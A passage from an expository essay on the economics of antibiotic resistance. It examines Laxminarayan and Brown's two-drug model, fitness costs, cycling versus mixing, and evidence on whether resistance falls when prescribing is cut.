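If both drugs are free, the planner uses only the more effective one until the two are equally effective, and then uses both. The table is based on the effectiveness levels that Laxminarayan and Brown use for Harborview, 0.96 for tobramycin and 0.81 for gentamicin, and on the assumption that both drugs lose effectiveness equally fast. It shows the share of all treatments given by each of two dates that would have worked, with time measured in units of about one treated infection.

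| Policy | After 1.7 units | After 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| Tobramycin alone, then both | 90% | 79% |
| Half of patients on each drug throughout | 83% | 74% |
| Gentamicin alone | 63% | 40% |

Each drug works less well the more doctors have used it, so the next treatment does the most good with whichever drug is more effective at the time. At any date, a hospital that follows this rule has cured the largest possible share of the patients it has treated. This helps explain why neither the interest rate nor the value of a cure affects the solution, a result Laxminarayan and Brown found curious. It also explains why the rule has only a modest advantage over the half-and-half policy. Both eventually produce the same number of cures per infected person, but the planner's rule produces them sooner.

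Starting with the worse drug would be a more serious mistake. Its effectiveness would fall towards zero and never meet that of the better drug, which would never be used. In the model, the unused drug's user cost would keep growing at the rate of interest, although a stock that nobody will ever use is worth nothing. A mathematical condition called a transversality condition rules out such paths.

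The length of the first phase follows from the odds of resistance. While every patient receives drug 2, its odds of resistance, (1 − *w*2)/*w*2, grow by a factor of e^T over a time *T*. The phase ends when they reach the odds for drug 1, which have not changed because nobody is taking it. Setting the two equal and solving for *T* gives

T = ln[w2(1 − w1) / (w1(1 − w2))]

where *w*1 and *w*2 are the starting levels. For tobramycin the odds of resistance have to rise from 0.042 to 0.235, or 5.6 times, so *T* is ln 5.6, or about 1.7 units. The formula that Laxminarayan and Brown print has *k*·*T* where this one has *T*. That would be correct if the hospital were running down drug 1, but *k* plays no part in the depletion of drug 2.

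### Ten patients to one

Once the two drugs are equally effective, the planner keeps them equal. If one drug fell behind, the next patient would do better with the other, and the planner would go back to using that one alone. The two drugs lose effectiveness at the same rate only if k·f1 = f2, which means that

f1/f2 = 1/k

When *k* is 1, half of the patients get each drug. When *k* is 0.1, ten patients get drug 1 for every one who gets drug 2, a split of about 91% to 9%. The two drugs then lose effectiveness one eleventh as fast as drug 2 would if everyone took it.

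Laxminarayan and Brown compare *k* to the thickness of a layer of ore. A company with two mines extracts less from the one where good ore runs out sooner, to keep extraction costs equal between them. The hardier antibiotic has a higher user cost per unit of effectiveness, ten times as high when *k* is 0.1, because each unit will cure more people. But each treatment uses up only a tenth as much effectiveness, so the user cost per patient is the same for both drugs.

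### Why the user cost does not keep up with interest

A drug held in reserve gains value at the rate of interest, like Hotelling's oil. Once doctors prescribe it, the effectiveness that remains also yields cures in the meantime. Those cures are a return on the stock, much like the rent from a house, and an owner who collects rent needs less of a rise in the house's price to be willing to hold it. For drug 1, Laxminarayan and Brown obtain

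growth rate of μ1 = ρ − k·f1·w1

The user cost of a drug in use can fall, rather than just rise more slowly than the rate of interest. Suppose two similar drugs share the patients equally and each has an effectiveness of 0.81. At the paper's interest rate of 0.4% a month and recovery rate under treatment of 2.55 a month, the formula implies that the user cost falls by more than half within a month. In the paper's simulations, the user costs of both drugs fall from the moment joint use begins. A rising user cost is therefore a sign that a drug is being held in reserve, while the user cost of a heavily used drug can fall simply because there is less and less effectiveness left to protect.

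### Why patients would choose the same order

A patient who pays nothing for either drug wants the one more likely to work. The planner wants the same, and Laxminarayan points out that in theory no policy is needed to align their choices. Even the ten-to-one ratio could arise without a policy. If too many patients took drug 2, it would become slightly less effective than drug 1, and the next patients would choose drug 1 until the drugs were equally effective again. Patients or their doctors would need up-to-date figures on resistance to notice such small differences.

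In this version of the model, patients use antibiotics as the planner would want, which is odd for a shared resource because each patient still ignores the effectiveness lost to others. The planner also wants everyone treated at once with the best drug available, since unused effectiveness does not grow and restraint would only postpone cures.

Patient and planner may disagree once resistance has a fitness cost, because the planner may then want some patients to take the less effective drug first, which no patient would choose. Laxminarayan does not treat their agreement without that cost as a reason to leave prescribing alone. In a popular article of the same year, *Fighting Antibiotic Resistance* (2001), Laxminarayan argues for economic incentives that would make people and drug manufacturers weigh the costs of antibiotics as well as the benefits, because doctors naturally focus on the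 patient in front of them.

### Adding the price of the drugs

Gentamicin and tobramycin are both aminoglycosides, but tobramycin was far more expensive. From 1986 to 1997, the average wholesale price of 80 milligrams was $0.11 for gentamicin and $4.95 for tobramycin. Harborview's patients received about 700 milligrams on average, so the drug alone cost $0.96 per treatment for gentamicin and about $43 for tobramycin. The cost of giving the drug through a drip was about the same for both.

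If the two drugs start out equally effective, the planner now begins with gentamicin, which is cheaper. Each treatment makes gentamicin slightly less effective, until the extra cures from tobramycin are worth the extra $42. A hospital that considered only its present patients would start using tobramycin when tobramycin's effectiveness exceeded gentamicin's by 42/*b*, where *b* is the dollar value of a cure. Tobramycin would have to cure 21 more patients in every hundred if a cure is worth $200, but only about two more if it is worth $2,000. A planner who also counts the infections that each cure prevents has reason to start using tobramycin sooner.

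Laxminarayan and Brown ran both cases numerically, over a finite period instead of an endless one. At $200 a cure, the best policy was to use gentamicin alone for nine months and then both drugs together, with tobramycin remaining the more effective. At $2,000, the price difference hardly mattered, and the hospital would use both drugs almost from the start. When they left out drug prices and started from the Harborview levels of 0.96 and 0.81, the planner used tobramycin alone until the two drugs were equally effective, as the theory predicts.

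The recommendation therefore depends heavily on what a cure is worth, and neither figure measures that very well. Harborview's doctors mentioned $2,000 as the lump sum that Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid the hospital for treating most infectious illnesses. Recovery could be worth far more to the patient than that payment. Laxminarayan and Brown chose $200 as a lower bound. The nine months on gentamicin alone follow from a low estimate of what patients gain. *Pseudomonas* infections can kill, and if a cure were worth $20,000, a difference of two patients in a thousand would justify the more expensive drug.

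### Should a hospital always use both drugs?

The epidemiologists Bonhoeffer, Lipsitch and Levin had already compared three policies for using two antibiotics in *Evaluating treatment protocols to prevent antibiotic resistance* (1997): alternating between the drugs over time, giving each drug to half of the patients, and giving every patient both. They concluded that alternating was always worse than using both drugs at once. *Evolutionary epidemiology models to predict the dynamics of antibiotic resistance* explains the intuition for two drugs that are alike. While a hospital relies on one drug for a long time, bacteria resistant to that drug spread, and most prescriptions stop working.

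Laxminarayan and Brown say their result contradicts that of Bonhoeffer and colleagues, and attribute the difference to Bonhoeffer and colleagues leaving out economic costs. Costs explain only part of the difference, because Laxminarayan and Brown recommend using one drug alone for a period even when both drugs are free, if the drugs start at different levels of effectiveness. When the two drugs are equal in effectiveness, durability and cost, Laxminarayan and Brown also recommend giving each to half of the patients.

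Most of the disagreement comes from the assumption that the two drugs are alike. If one drug cures 96% of infections and the other 81%, splitting the first patients evenly between them cures 88.5%, while giving them all the better drug cures 96%. Biologists have since moved closer to the economists' position. Beardmore and Peña-Miller (2010) argue that allocating drugs to patients at random can be the best policy only in rare theoretical cases. *Antibiotic Cycling and Antibiotic Mixing* also drops the assumption of symmetry, because a hospital is unlikely to always admit patients with the two kinds of resistant infection at the same rate.

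The other part of the disagreement is about costs, which include more than the price of a dose. Laxminarayan notes that a hospital that stocks a second drug also pays for shelf space and for returning expired supplies. Manufacturers can add to this cost. Ortho-McNeil offered hospitals its lowest price for the antibiotic levofloxacin only if they kept a rival's drug, ciprofloxacin, off their formularies, however much levofloxacin they bought. Such fixed costs and discounts can make it cheaper to use one drug at a time, even where using two at once would be better biologically.

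Bonhoeffer and colleagues compared three policies, including giving both drugs to the same patient, which Laxminarayan and Brown rule out. That policy did best when Bonhoeffer and colleagues counted uninfected people over a fixed period. When they counted only until half of infections resisted both drugs, giving the two drugs to different patients did best.

More than twenty years of modelling have not settled how treatment policies rank. Uecker and Bonhoeffer (2021), in *Antibiotic treatment protocols revisited*, reviewed the studies and found that drug combinations tend to do best, but that no policy is best under all conditions. In one of their own examples, combinations gave the most uninfected patients in the first year, but also took the least time to raise the share of patients carrying bacteria resistant to both drugs to 10%. They recommend that modellers test unequal shares of the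 two drugs and note that this literature still leaves out economic costs.

The two fields do agree on the goal. Uecker and Bonhoeffer prefer to judge a policy by how many patients it treats successfully, because a hospital could avoid resistance by treating nobody. Laxminarayan makes the same objection to minimising resistance for its own sake. Under Laxminarayan and Brown's objective, a planner values cures and counts resistance only for the cures it prevents, so the objection doesn't apply.

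### Three weeks or twelve years?

The Harborview results include dates as well as an order of use, and the dates are hard to reconcile with the numbers behind them. In theory, tobramycin's effectiveness falls from 0.96 to 0.81 in 1.7 units of time if every infected patient receives it. At Laxminarayan and Brown's recovery rate of 2.55 a month, that is about three weeks. Yet 0.96 and 0.81 are their medians for two drugs over 12 years of records, in a hospital that was prescribing both. For the same decline to take 12 years, doctors would have to be treating only about one infected patient in 200 with the drug at any time.

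The nine months on gentamicin are no easier to explain. If gentamicin were used on every patient at this rate, its effectiveness would fall 0.21 below tobramycin's in about 12 days if both started at 0.81, and in about 25 days if both started at 0.96. After nine months it would cure fewer than one infection in a hundred million. To last nine months, it would have to lose effectiveness some ten to twenty times more slowly.

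The simulations cannot have used the listed rate in monthly steps either. Under their equation for infection, a month's treatment with a drug that works in 96% of cases would take the infected share from 10% to about minus 14%. Laxminarayan and Brown must have used shorter steps or a different rate. Their listed transmission rate, 0.01, is also puzzling. Infection rebounds in their simulations after the drugs fail, which can happen only if untreated patients recover at a rate below 0.01. If the transmission rate is monthly like the others, an untreated infection would last more than eight years on average.

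Harborview's records suggest a much slower loss. Laxminarayan's 1999 doctoral thesis, which contains an earlier version of Laxminarayan and Brown's model, estimated directly that a 10% rise in the number of patients on gentamicin increased resistance to it by only 0.23%. In the model, at the listed rate, with gentamicin's effectiveness at 0.81 and half of infected patients receiving it, a 10% increase in treatment would leave resistance about 7% higher after one month, thirty times the estimated effect.

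The gap could have several causes. Most infected patients may have received other drugs. New patients also bring in bacteria from outside, which a model of a closed hospital leaves out. Resistance may also carry a fitness cost, which would restore some effectiveness whenever use was light. Laxminarayan and Brown found a positive fitness cost in the same records before setting it to zero.

### Using the result as advice

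The order of use stays the same if both drugs lose effectiveness faster or slower by the same factor. If they lose it twenty times more slowly than the listed rate implies, every phase lasts twenty times longer, but if the drugs are free, the planner still switches when the two are equally effective. A hospital could therefore apply the rule by regularly testing bacteria and comparing the results, without forecasting when to switch. An instruction to keep tobramycin off the formulary for nine months would be much less well supported, because it depends on the estimated rate.

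Even a rule based on test results needs the two drugs to have separate stocks of effectiveness, which is doubtful for two aminoglycosides. An appendix to Laxminarayan and Brown's paper gives a fuller equation that allows for overlap:

dw2/dt = −f2·w2(1 − w2) − f1·(w12 − w1·w2)

Here *w*12 is the share of infections susceptible to both drugs. If resistance to one drug is unrelated to resistance to the other, *w*12 equals *w*1·*w*2 and the last term disappears. Suppose instead that every tobramycin-resistant infection at Harborview also resisted gentamicin. Then *w*12 would be 0.81 instead of 0.78. If the hospital used gentamicin first to save money and kept tobramycin in reserve, each patient treated with gentamicin would use up tobramycin's effectiveness about 84% as fast as a patient treated with tobramycin.

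The missing fitness cost is a bigger problem for the advice, because it can change the order in which drugs should be used as well as the timing. If drugs recover effectiveness while unused, resting one has a value that the model omits. When Laxminarayan added fitness costs, the drug whose resistance carried the larger fitness cost had the higher user cost, and equal effectiveness was no longer the general signal for using both drugs. Laxminarayan also warned that a two-drug model could then lead to the wrong policy, since two drugs may be too few to treat everyone without depleting both.

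## Does effectiveness recover when use falls?

Laxminarayan gives the example of bacteria that resist an antibiotic by growing a thicker cell wall. The wall keeps the drug out, but building it takes resources that other bacteria spend on multiplying. If resistance carries a fitness cost like this, doctors may be able to keep using an antibiotic at a moderate rate forever. Laxminarayan and Brown's main model sets this cost to zero.

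### How much treatment can a drug withstand?

Herrmann represents the fitness cost as a difference in recovery rates: untreated patients get over a resistant infection faster than a susceptible one. Call this difference Δ, and let *a* be the amount that treatment adds to the recovery rate from a susceptible infection. If doctors treat a fraction *f* of patients, treatment holds back the susceptible strain by *a*·*f*, while the fitness cost holds back the resistant strain by Δ. The odds of resistance therefore grow at the rate *a*·*f* − Δ, and the depletion equation becomes

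dw/dt = w(1 − w)(Δ − a·f)

Effectiveness holds steady when the last bracket is zero, which happens when the treated fraction is

f* = Δ/a

If doctors treat a smaller fraction than this, effectiveness recovers. If they treat a larger one, it declines towards zero.

Suppose that each day 1% of untreated patients recover from a susceptible infection and 2% from a resistant one, and that treatment adds 10 percentage points to the recovery rate for susceptible infections. The threshold is then 0.01/0.10, so doctors can treat a tenth of infected patients indefinitely without reducing the drug's effectiveness. If they treat everyone instead, effectiveness falls from 99% to 50% in 51 days. If they then stop using the drug, effectiveness takes 460 days to return to 99%, because the odds of resistance fall by only 1% a day after rising by 9% a day during treatment.

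The threshold is the same whether the drug works in half of infections or nearly all of them, because loss and recovery are both proportional to *w*(1 − *w*). In a fishery, by contrast, a half-depleted stock usually grows fastest and supports the largest steady catch. At the threshold rate of antibiotic use, more treatments work when effectiveness is high, so a planner willing to wait for benefits has a reason to let a drug that has lost effectiveness recover before using it at that rate.

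Preserving a drug does not necessarily reduce infections. In Herrmann's model, more people are infected in the long run when the drug stays fully effective than when it fails completely. If the transmission rate in the example is 4% a day and doctors treat 5% of patients, the susceptible strain takes over and 62.5% of people are infected. If doctors treat everyone until the drug fails, the figure settles at 50%, because people clear the resistant strain sooner. This comparison does not account for how ill the infected people are, or whether doctors could still cure those in danger.

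### Spend one drug, or ration it?

In *Dynamics of Antibiotic Use*, Wilen and Msangi (2003) studied whether a planner with a single renewable antibiotic should treat aggressively or hold back to preserve susceptibility. They also considered reducing transmission through better infection control.

In the example above, suppose there are always 100 infected people and the drug starts at 99% effectiveness. Treating all of them produces about 510 extra recoveries, nearly all in the first three months, after which the drug is useless. Treating ten at a time produces about one extra recovery a day indefinitely, so its total overtakes that of the first policy after about 17 months. Treating everyone would come out ahead only if the interest rate were at least around 0.2% a day. Holding the number of infected people at 100 leaves out one advantage of treating everyone, which is that infections become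 rarer for a while.

But rationing leaves 90 of the 100 people untreated at any time. That might be tolerable for an infection most people get over by themselves, but it would be unacceptable for a bloodstream infection. Infection control reduces the number of people left untreated without changing the threshold, Δ/*a*, which does not depend on the transmission rate. Doctors can still treat only a tenth of patients sustainably, but if there are 20 patients instead of 100, 18 go untreated instead of 90.

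### Ten drugs or two

More drugs would also help. In Laxminarayan's many-drug model, time is again measured in units that make *a* equal to 1, so the fraction of patients each drug can treat indefinitely equals its fitness cost. To treat all its patients indefinitely, a hospital needs drugs whose fitness costs add up to at least 1. If each drug has a fitness cost of 0.1, the hospital needs ten. With only two, it can treat a fifth of its patients indefinitely. Each drug must be a separate stock of effectiveness, and because of cross-resistance, ten products may amount to far fewer than ten stocks.

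If a hospital treats every patient with one of two such drugs, both will eventually stop working. When each drug goes to half of the patients, the odds of resistance grow at a rate of 0.4, compared with 0.5 without a fitness cost. Effectiveness then falls from 0.99 to 0.5 in 11.5 units of time instead of 9.2. Laxminarayan considers this combination of assumptions misleading because it turns a renewable resource back into a nonrenewable one that runs out a little later.

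*Using Antibiotics When Resistance Is Renewable* (Rowthorn and Brown, 2003) makes a similar pair of assumptions and works out the best path for two drugs when every patient receives treatment. By Laxminarayan's argument, such a path can end in a steady state only if the two fitness costs average at least a half, which means resistance must greatly shorten an untreated infection. If the average is lower, the model can still rank the drugs but can't describe sustainable use.

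### Why the worse drug may come first

The fitness cost also changes the order in which a planner should use drugs. Under Laxminarayan's rule, the planner starts with the drug that has the lowest *r*(1 − *w*), where *r* is now the drug's fitness cost and 1 − *w* is resistance to it. The planner adds a second drug when this value is the same for both drugs.

Suppose resistance to drug A has a fitness cost of 0.2 and drug A fails in 5 infections out of 1,000. Drug B has a fitness cost of 0.05 and fails in 15 out of 1,000. Multiplying the fitness cost by the failure rate gives 0.001 for A and 0.00075 for B. The planner starts with B because its product is lower, even though it fails three times as often.

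In the model, A is worth holding back because its durability makes its effectiveness more valuable. In the long run A can treat a fifth of all patients indefinitely and B only a twentieth, so a unit of A's effectiveness has four times the user cost. A doctor might prefer to use A, since resistance to it builds up more slowly with use, and Laxminarayan acknowledges that the rule looks strange from a medical point of view.

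Every patient would choose A, so patients' choices now differ from the planner's. They still differ once both drugs are in use, because the planner keeps the two products equal, and resistance to B ends up four times as common as resistance to A. At Laxminarayan and Brown's interest rate of 0.4% a month, and if the illness each cure prevents in others is worth a quarter as much as the cure itself, resistance settles at about 1% for A and 4% for B. Some patients must therefore keep receiving B, although it is slightly worse for them.

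The proof of this rule applies only when the interest rate exceeds r(1 − *w*) for the drug held in reserve. At an interest rate of 0.4% a month, that means fewer than 0.8% of infections must be resistant to drug A. For drugs that have already lost much of their effectiveness, the model supports resting them more strongly than it supports any particular order of use.

### Cycling and mixing

Hospitals have tried to exploit the fitness cost of resistance by cycling, which means withdrawing a drug until it recovers and then bringing it back. The alternative is mixing, in which different patients receive different drugs at the same time. Bonhoeffer, Lipsitch and Levin found that two identical drugs should be mixed rather than cycled, and this holds even when the fitness cost is large.

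Suppose two drugs each work in 90% of infections, and resistance to each carries a fitness cost of 0.5. If half of the patients receive each drug, both stay at 90% indefinitely. If the hospital instead gives everyone the first drug for seven weeks, its effectiveness falls to 50%, while that of the unused drug rises only to 99%. Over the next seven weeks, when everyone receives the second drug, both return to 90%. With a constant number of infections, 85% of treatments work over the whole cycle, compared with 90% under the even split. Cycling does worse because a drug that already works in most infections has little room to improve while it is rested, but can lose much of its effectiveness while it is in use. Switching every week would nearly eliminate the difference, because very rapid cycling is much like giving each drug to half of the patients.

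Laxminarayan shows that costs can reverse this ranking. At $200 a cure, the loss from seven-week cycling is worth about $1,100 for every 100 patients. If keeping a second drug on the formulary costs more than that, the hospital does better to stock one drug at a time. Switching drugs must also cost something, or the best policy would be to switch back and forth continually. Hospitals do face this cost, because they have to revise the formulary and teach doctors and nurses to use the new drug. The more a switch costs, the longer the hospital should stay with each drug.

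The case for cycling two antibiotics rests entirely on the pharmacy's costs, just as the planting cost makes it worth waiting to fell and replant a stand of trees in the standard forestry model. The fitness cost of resistance to each drug determines how the cycle is divided. If the fitness costs are 0.6 and 0.4, the first drug is used 60% of the time.

### What happened when prescribing fell

All of this depends on whether effectiveness recovers. Pennings (2026), in *Drug resistance reversal*, collected cases in which resistance fell after people used less of a drug, and a few in which it did not. The table combines some of these cases with the London figures from *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* and a gonorrhoea case from *A socio-ecological System Dynamics model of antimicrobial use and resistance* (Redman-White, Kopainsky and colleagues,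 2026).

| Drug and bacterium | Change in use | Resistance before | Resistance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrolides, group A streptococci, Finland | Down by about half in the early 1990s | 19% (1993) | 8.6% (1996) |
| Sulfonamides, *E. coli*, London | Down 97% nationally, 1991–1999 | 39.2% | 45.8% |
| Trimethoprim, *E. coli*, Kronoberg, Sweden | Down 85% for two years, 2004–2006 | – | No significant change in trend |
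| Quinolones, *E. coli*, Israel | Down by half for a short time from 2001 | 12% | 9% |
| Cefixime, gonorrhoea, one group of UK patients | No longer a recommended first treatment | 33% (2010) | 1% (2014) |
| Avoparcin, *Enterococcus faecium*, Danish chickens | Ban in 1995 | About 75% | 0–5% after a few years |
| Colistin, *E. coli*, Chinese pigs | Ban in 2017 | Nearly 50% (2015) | Below 5% (2018) |

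In Finland, most of the reduction came between 1991 and 1992, when macrolide use fell from 2.4 to 1.4 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants. Resistance peaked a year later, and the odds of resistance dropped by 60% between 1993 and 1996, even though people were still taking more than half as much of the drug as before. If the fitness cost explains the decline, the sustainable threshold must lie above the lower level of use. But the equation predicts that resistance starts to fall as soon as use drops below the threshold, so it doesn't explain the one-year delay. There was also no comparison group, so the resistant strains may have been declining for other reasons.

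The British case is the clearest example of effectiveness failing to recover. *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK* (2001) compared two collections of more than 350 samples each, taken at the Royal London Hospital in 1991 and 1999. Doctors had almost stopped prescribing sulfonamides between those years, yet resistance was slightly more common in 1999. The samples came from a single hospital, but Pennings notes that resistance was still high in 2004.

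Kronoberg comes closer to an experiment, because health officials planned the reduction and a neighbouring county that made no such change served as a comparison. Reports differ on the small change in resistance that followed. According to Pennings, resistance fell slightly in Kronoberg and rose slightly next door, while *Utilizing collateral effects of antibiotic resistance to sustain antibiotic efficacy* describes a slight increase in Kronoberg. The researchers could not detect a fitness cost in the laboratory, according to One Health Trust's (2010) summary of the study. The result therefore matches the equation, which predicts that if Δ is zero, an 85% cut slows the rise in resistance to about a seventh of its former pace and no cut can reverse it. But two years is a short test, and Pennings reports that a sustained reduction in England from 2015 to 2023 lowered trimethoprim resistance,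 though very slowly.

The Danish ban allows a more direct estimate of the fitness cost. When nobody uses a drug, *f* is zero and the odds of resistance fall at the rate Δ. Resistance in Danish chickens went from about 75% to 40% in the first year and to 20% in the second, so the odds fell twelvefold in two years. The Chinese figures are harder to interpret because resistance in pigs was already falling before the ban.

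No single safe level of use appears to apply to every antibiotic. In the late 1990s Austin and colleagues proposed that resistance appears once use of an antibiotic or its class passes a threshold, and *Antibiotic consumption and resistance of gram-negative pathogens (collateral damage)* puts this threshold at 15 to 25 daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants a day. But in Finland, 19% of streptococci were resistant to macrolides when use was far below that level, and sulfonamides did not regain their effectiveness even when use was close to zero. In Herrmann's equation the threshold depends on the fitness cost, so it must differ between drugs and between bacteria.

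### How a fitness cost can disappear

A fitness cost may not last. Bacteria that resist a drug can acquire further mutations, called compensatory mutations, that remove the cost but keep the resistance. Δ then shrinks towards zero, and so does the sustainable fraction. A drug that doctors could once have rested and reused becomes nonrenewable. These mutations have more chances to arise when resistant bacteria are more numerous and persist for longer, which is a reason to cut use early. Researchers readily observe compensation in the laboratory, but *The evolution of antibiotic resistance in Europe, 1998–2019* (Emons, Blanquart and Lehtinen, 2025) describes its importance in real populations as unclear.

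Plasmids can also sustain resistance to one drug by carrying it alongside resistance to others. In *Plasmids imparting sulfonamide resistance in Escherichia coli*, Bean, Livermore and Hall examined 38 plasmids carrying *sul2*, the most common sulfonamide resistance gene in British *E. coli*, to find out why resistance had persisted. Where a plasmid also carries resistance to drugs that doctors still prescribe, using those drugs favours sulfonamide resistance too. Farmers' continued use of sulfonamides is another possible cause. In both cases, sulfonamide resistance may have reduced the bacteria's fitness all along, with the effect hidden by selection from these other uses.

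Finland's experience with trimethoprim was very different from its experience with macrolides. *Regional Dissemination of a Trimethoprim-Resistance Gene Cassette via a Successful Transposable Element* reports that resistance in *E. coli* from urinary infections rose from about 10% to 40% between 1978 and 1984, and kept rising after doctors withdrew the drug. The resistance gene was on a transposon, a piece of DNA that can move between plasmids and the bacterium's chromosome. Bacteria are much less likely to lose the gene when it is on the chromosome.

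On average, resistance moderately slows bacterial growth in the laboratory. Redman-White and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which resistance carried on plasmids reduced bacteria's maximum growth rate by 9% and resistance from chromosomal mutations by 21%. These percentages cannot be used directly in Δ/*a*, which depends on how resistance affects the length of time people stay infected.

### Quinolones and the problem of selective reporting

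The evidence for recovery is broadest for the quinolones. Between 2011 and 2021, prescriptions fell in 16 European countries that Pennings studied, and resistance in *E. coli* fell in all of them except Sweden. In three countries where prescriptions rose, resistance rose too. Doctors in US Veterans Affairs hospitals cut prescriptions of fluoroquinolones, the main modern quinolones, by more than 80% between 2007 and 2022, and resistance fell in most of the bacteria surveyed.

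Effectiveness recovers much less in individual people. In a study of 60 volunteers who took a short course of ciprofloxacin, most of those whose gut bacteria became resistant still showed no reversal after 70 days. Pennings calls this difference between populations and individuals an apparent contradiction. A possible explanation is that a population can recover as people pick up susceptible strains from one another, even if the resistant strain in any one gut hardly changes. If so, recovery depends on transmission and will be slow wherever the resistant strain is already common.

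Pennings looked for cases where resistance fell after prescribing was cut, and warns that researchers may not publish, or even notice, cuts that achieve nothing. The true success rate is therefore probably lower than such a list suggests. Pennings also describes a meta-analysis of hospital studies with more mixed results. Reducing the use of fluoroquinolones and piperacillin-tazobactam lowered resistance in *Pseudomonas* and similar bacteria, but there was no evidence that reducing carbapenems or third-generation cephalosporins did. Several of those studies were too small to detect an effect, and in some the hospital had not reduced its use of the drug.

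### Resistance that levels off

In the equation with a fitness cost, if doctors consistently treat slightly more than the threshold fraction, resistance eventually reaches 100%, and if they treat slightly less, it falls to zero. The two strains coexist only if the fraction treated exactly equals the threshold. Real populations rarely behave like this. Penicillin resistance in *Staphylococcus aureus* did nearly reach 100%, but Blanquart, Lehtinen and Fraser (2017), in *An evolutionary model to predict the frequency of antibiotic resistance*, note that between 12% and 16% of European pneumococci had reduced susceptibility to penicillin, with no major trend over recent decades.

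Emons and colleagues tested how common this is. They used more than 3.3 million bacterial samples from serious infections in 30 European countries to trace resistance over time for 887 combinations of bacterium, drug and country. They fitted each combination with a simple curve rising or falling towards a limit of 100% or zero, a curve rising to a lower plateau, and a flat line. After they excluded the tenth of cases that none of these fitted well, 37% were flat, 21% had risen and then levelled off, about 20% were still rising, and 21% were falling. Even where resistance was rising, it rose slowly. At the median rate on the simple curve, it would take 165 years to go from 1% to 99%.

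The flat cases are weaker evidence than they look, because a very slow rise can appear flat over 20 years. The 21% that rose and then leveled off are stronger evidence, and the simple model is wrong for them.

One possible explanation is that people differ in how much treatment they receive. Suppose the sustainable fraction is 10%, and a fifth of infections occur in a group where doctors treat 30% of patients. Elsewhere they treat 5%. If the two groups rarely infect each other, resistance takes over in the first and dies out in the second, so overall effectiveness settles at 80%. With many groups, a general cut in prescribing would bring some of them below the sustainable fraction, and resistance would level off at a lower plateau. New resistant strains may also keep arising in treated patients and dying out elsewhere because of their fitness cost, which would also make the plateau rise with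 use. Biologists have not agreed on which mechanism matters most.

In Europe, resistance tends to plateau at a higher level in countries where people take more of the drug. Emons and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.33 across countries, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. To estimate how many deaths lower use would prevent, Singer and colleagues assumed that a lasting cut in use leads to a lasting drop in resistance, and this correlation supports that assumption. Within countries, resistance weakly followed year-to-year changes in hospital use (a correlation of 0.1) but did not follow changes in use outside hospitals. Plateaus may also creep upwards if bacteria evolve forms of resistance that reduce their fitness less.

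### Do doctors cause the plateaus?

Redman-White and colleagues propose instead that resistance levels off because doctors lose confidence in a failing drug and switch to others. They built this idea into a system dynamics model, which simulates stocks, flows and the delays between them. In one version, doctors judge the drug by how many patients it has recently cured. In the other, they have up-to-date surveillance figures and prescribe the drug in proportion to its effectiveness.

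Herrmann's equation shows how such a feedback could work. Suppose the fraction of patients who receive the drug always equals its effectiveness, and resistance spreads when that fraction is above 10%. At 60% effectiveness, doctors treat 60% of patients, so resistance spreads. As the drug gets worse, they use it less, until both its effectiveness and the treated fraction reach 10%. If effectiveness dropped any lower, use would fall below the threshold and the drug would start to recover. Effectiveness therefore stabilizes at 10%, with nine in ten treatments failing.

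Redman-White and colleagues found that surveillance makes effectiveness settle much sooner, within about six years at most instead of up to 40, and usually at a lower level. They suggest that this could be a net benefit because more patients with susceptible infections receive the drug. With the fitness values they use when varying the time lags, their equations settle at 52% effectiveness when doctors rely on experience, with about 5% of infected patients on the drug. With surveillance, effectiveness settles at 15%, with 23% of patients on the drug. In the model, surveillance therefore means about 1.4 times as many successful treatments at any time, but nine times as many failures. Surveillance can work differently in practice. British policy was to stop using cefixime for gonorrhoea once 5% of infections resisted it, which gave the drug a chance to recover.

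The simulations also can't show that plateaus require changes in prescribing, because in the model's equations resistance levels off at any constant rate of use, whatever doctors believe. If 5% of patients always took the drug, effectiveness would settle at 50%. Still, the feedback in Herrmann's equation suggests that changes in prescribing could be enough to produce a plateau.

The behavioural explanation predicts that effectiveness will rise and fall before it settles, because doctors react late. They keep prescribing a drug after it has begun to fail and avoid it after it has recovered. In the simulations these waves lasted from under 3 years to about 16, long enough for annual sampling to detect. The other explanations would not be expected to produce them. Emons and colleagues fitted only steady curves and flat lines, so their analysis was not designed to find waves.

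The explanation is least convincing for commensals such as the pneumococcus and *E. coli*, where plateaus are well documented. A doctor who prescribes amoxicillin for a sore throat learns nothing about resistance in the patient's gut, so has no reason to stop prescribing it.

### When is "nonrenewable" a fair description?

Whether effectiveness recovers depends on the combination of drug and bacterium. *E. coli* quickly regained susceptibility to colistin in Chinese pigs, but in London it had not regained susceptibility to sulfonamides after eight years. For sulfonamides and trimethoprim in *E. coli*, a model in which resistance has no fitness cost is a fair approximation over the ten or twenty years that a health service might plan for. However, *Temporal Trends of Escherichia coli Antimicrobial Resistance and Antibiotic Utilization* found that trimethoprim resistance fell in Australian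 care homes after use fell.

The approximation probably also suits penicillins and related drugs where *E. coli* carries certain plasmids for extended-spectrum beta-lactamases, enzymes that break these drugs down. Redman-White and colleagues cite evidence that some of these plasmids put the bacteria at little or no disadvantage and persist without any antibiotic. The approximation does not suit cefixime in gonorrhoea or avoparcin in chickens, where effectiveness recovered within a few years. It probably does not suit macrolides in group A streptococci either. Quinolones seem to recover, but slowly enough that a hospital planning for the next year or two could treat their effectiveness as fixed except for what the hospital itself uses up.

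The approximation is doubtful for gentamicin, one of the two drugs in Laxminarayan and Brown's Harborview study. They estimated a fitness cost for resistance to it. Laxminarayan also describes a hospital that switched from gentamicin to other drugs of the same class. Gentamicin resistance fell, but returned rapidly when doctors brought the drug back. The fall suggests a renewable stock. The equation predicts the quick return if resistant bacteria have become rare without disappearing and doctors go back to treating above the threshold.

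## What happens when anyone may use the stock?

Gentamicin has been off patent for decades, so any firm that meets the safety rules can make it, and no firm decides how much of it the world uses. Most writers expect overuse here because each buyer ignores the effectiveness lost to others. Eswaran and Gallini (2018) call this a well-known market failure, but one of the works they cite for it does not quite support them. Herrmann and Gaudet (2009), in *The economic dynamics of antibiotic efficacy under open access*, found that open access can leave a drug's effectiveness either below or above the level a planner would choose. Buyers also ignore the infections that their cure prevents in other people, which encourages underuse.

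### How free entry removes the user cost from the price

The course of treatment in the earlier example costs $5 to make and has a user cost of $3. If every firm charged $8, one of them could cut its price to $7, take its rivals' customers and still earn $2 a course. A new firm could then enter at $6. Entry continues until the price reaches $5, which covers the cost of production but none of the user cost.

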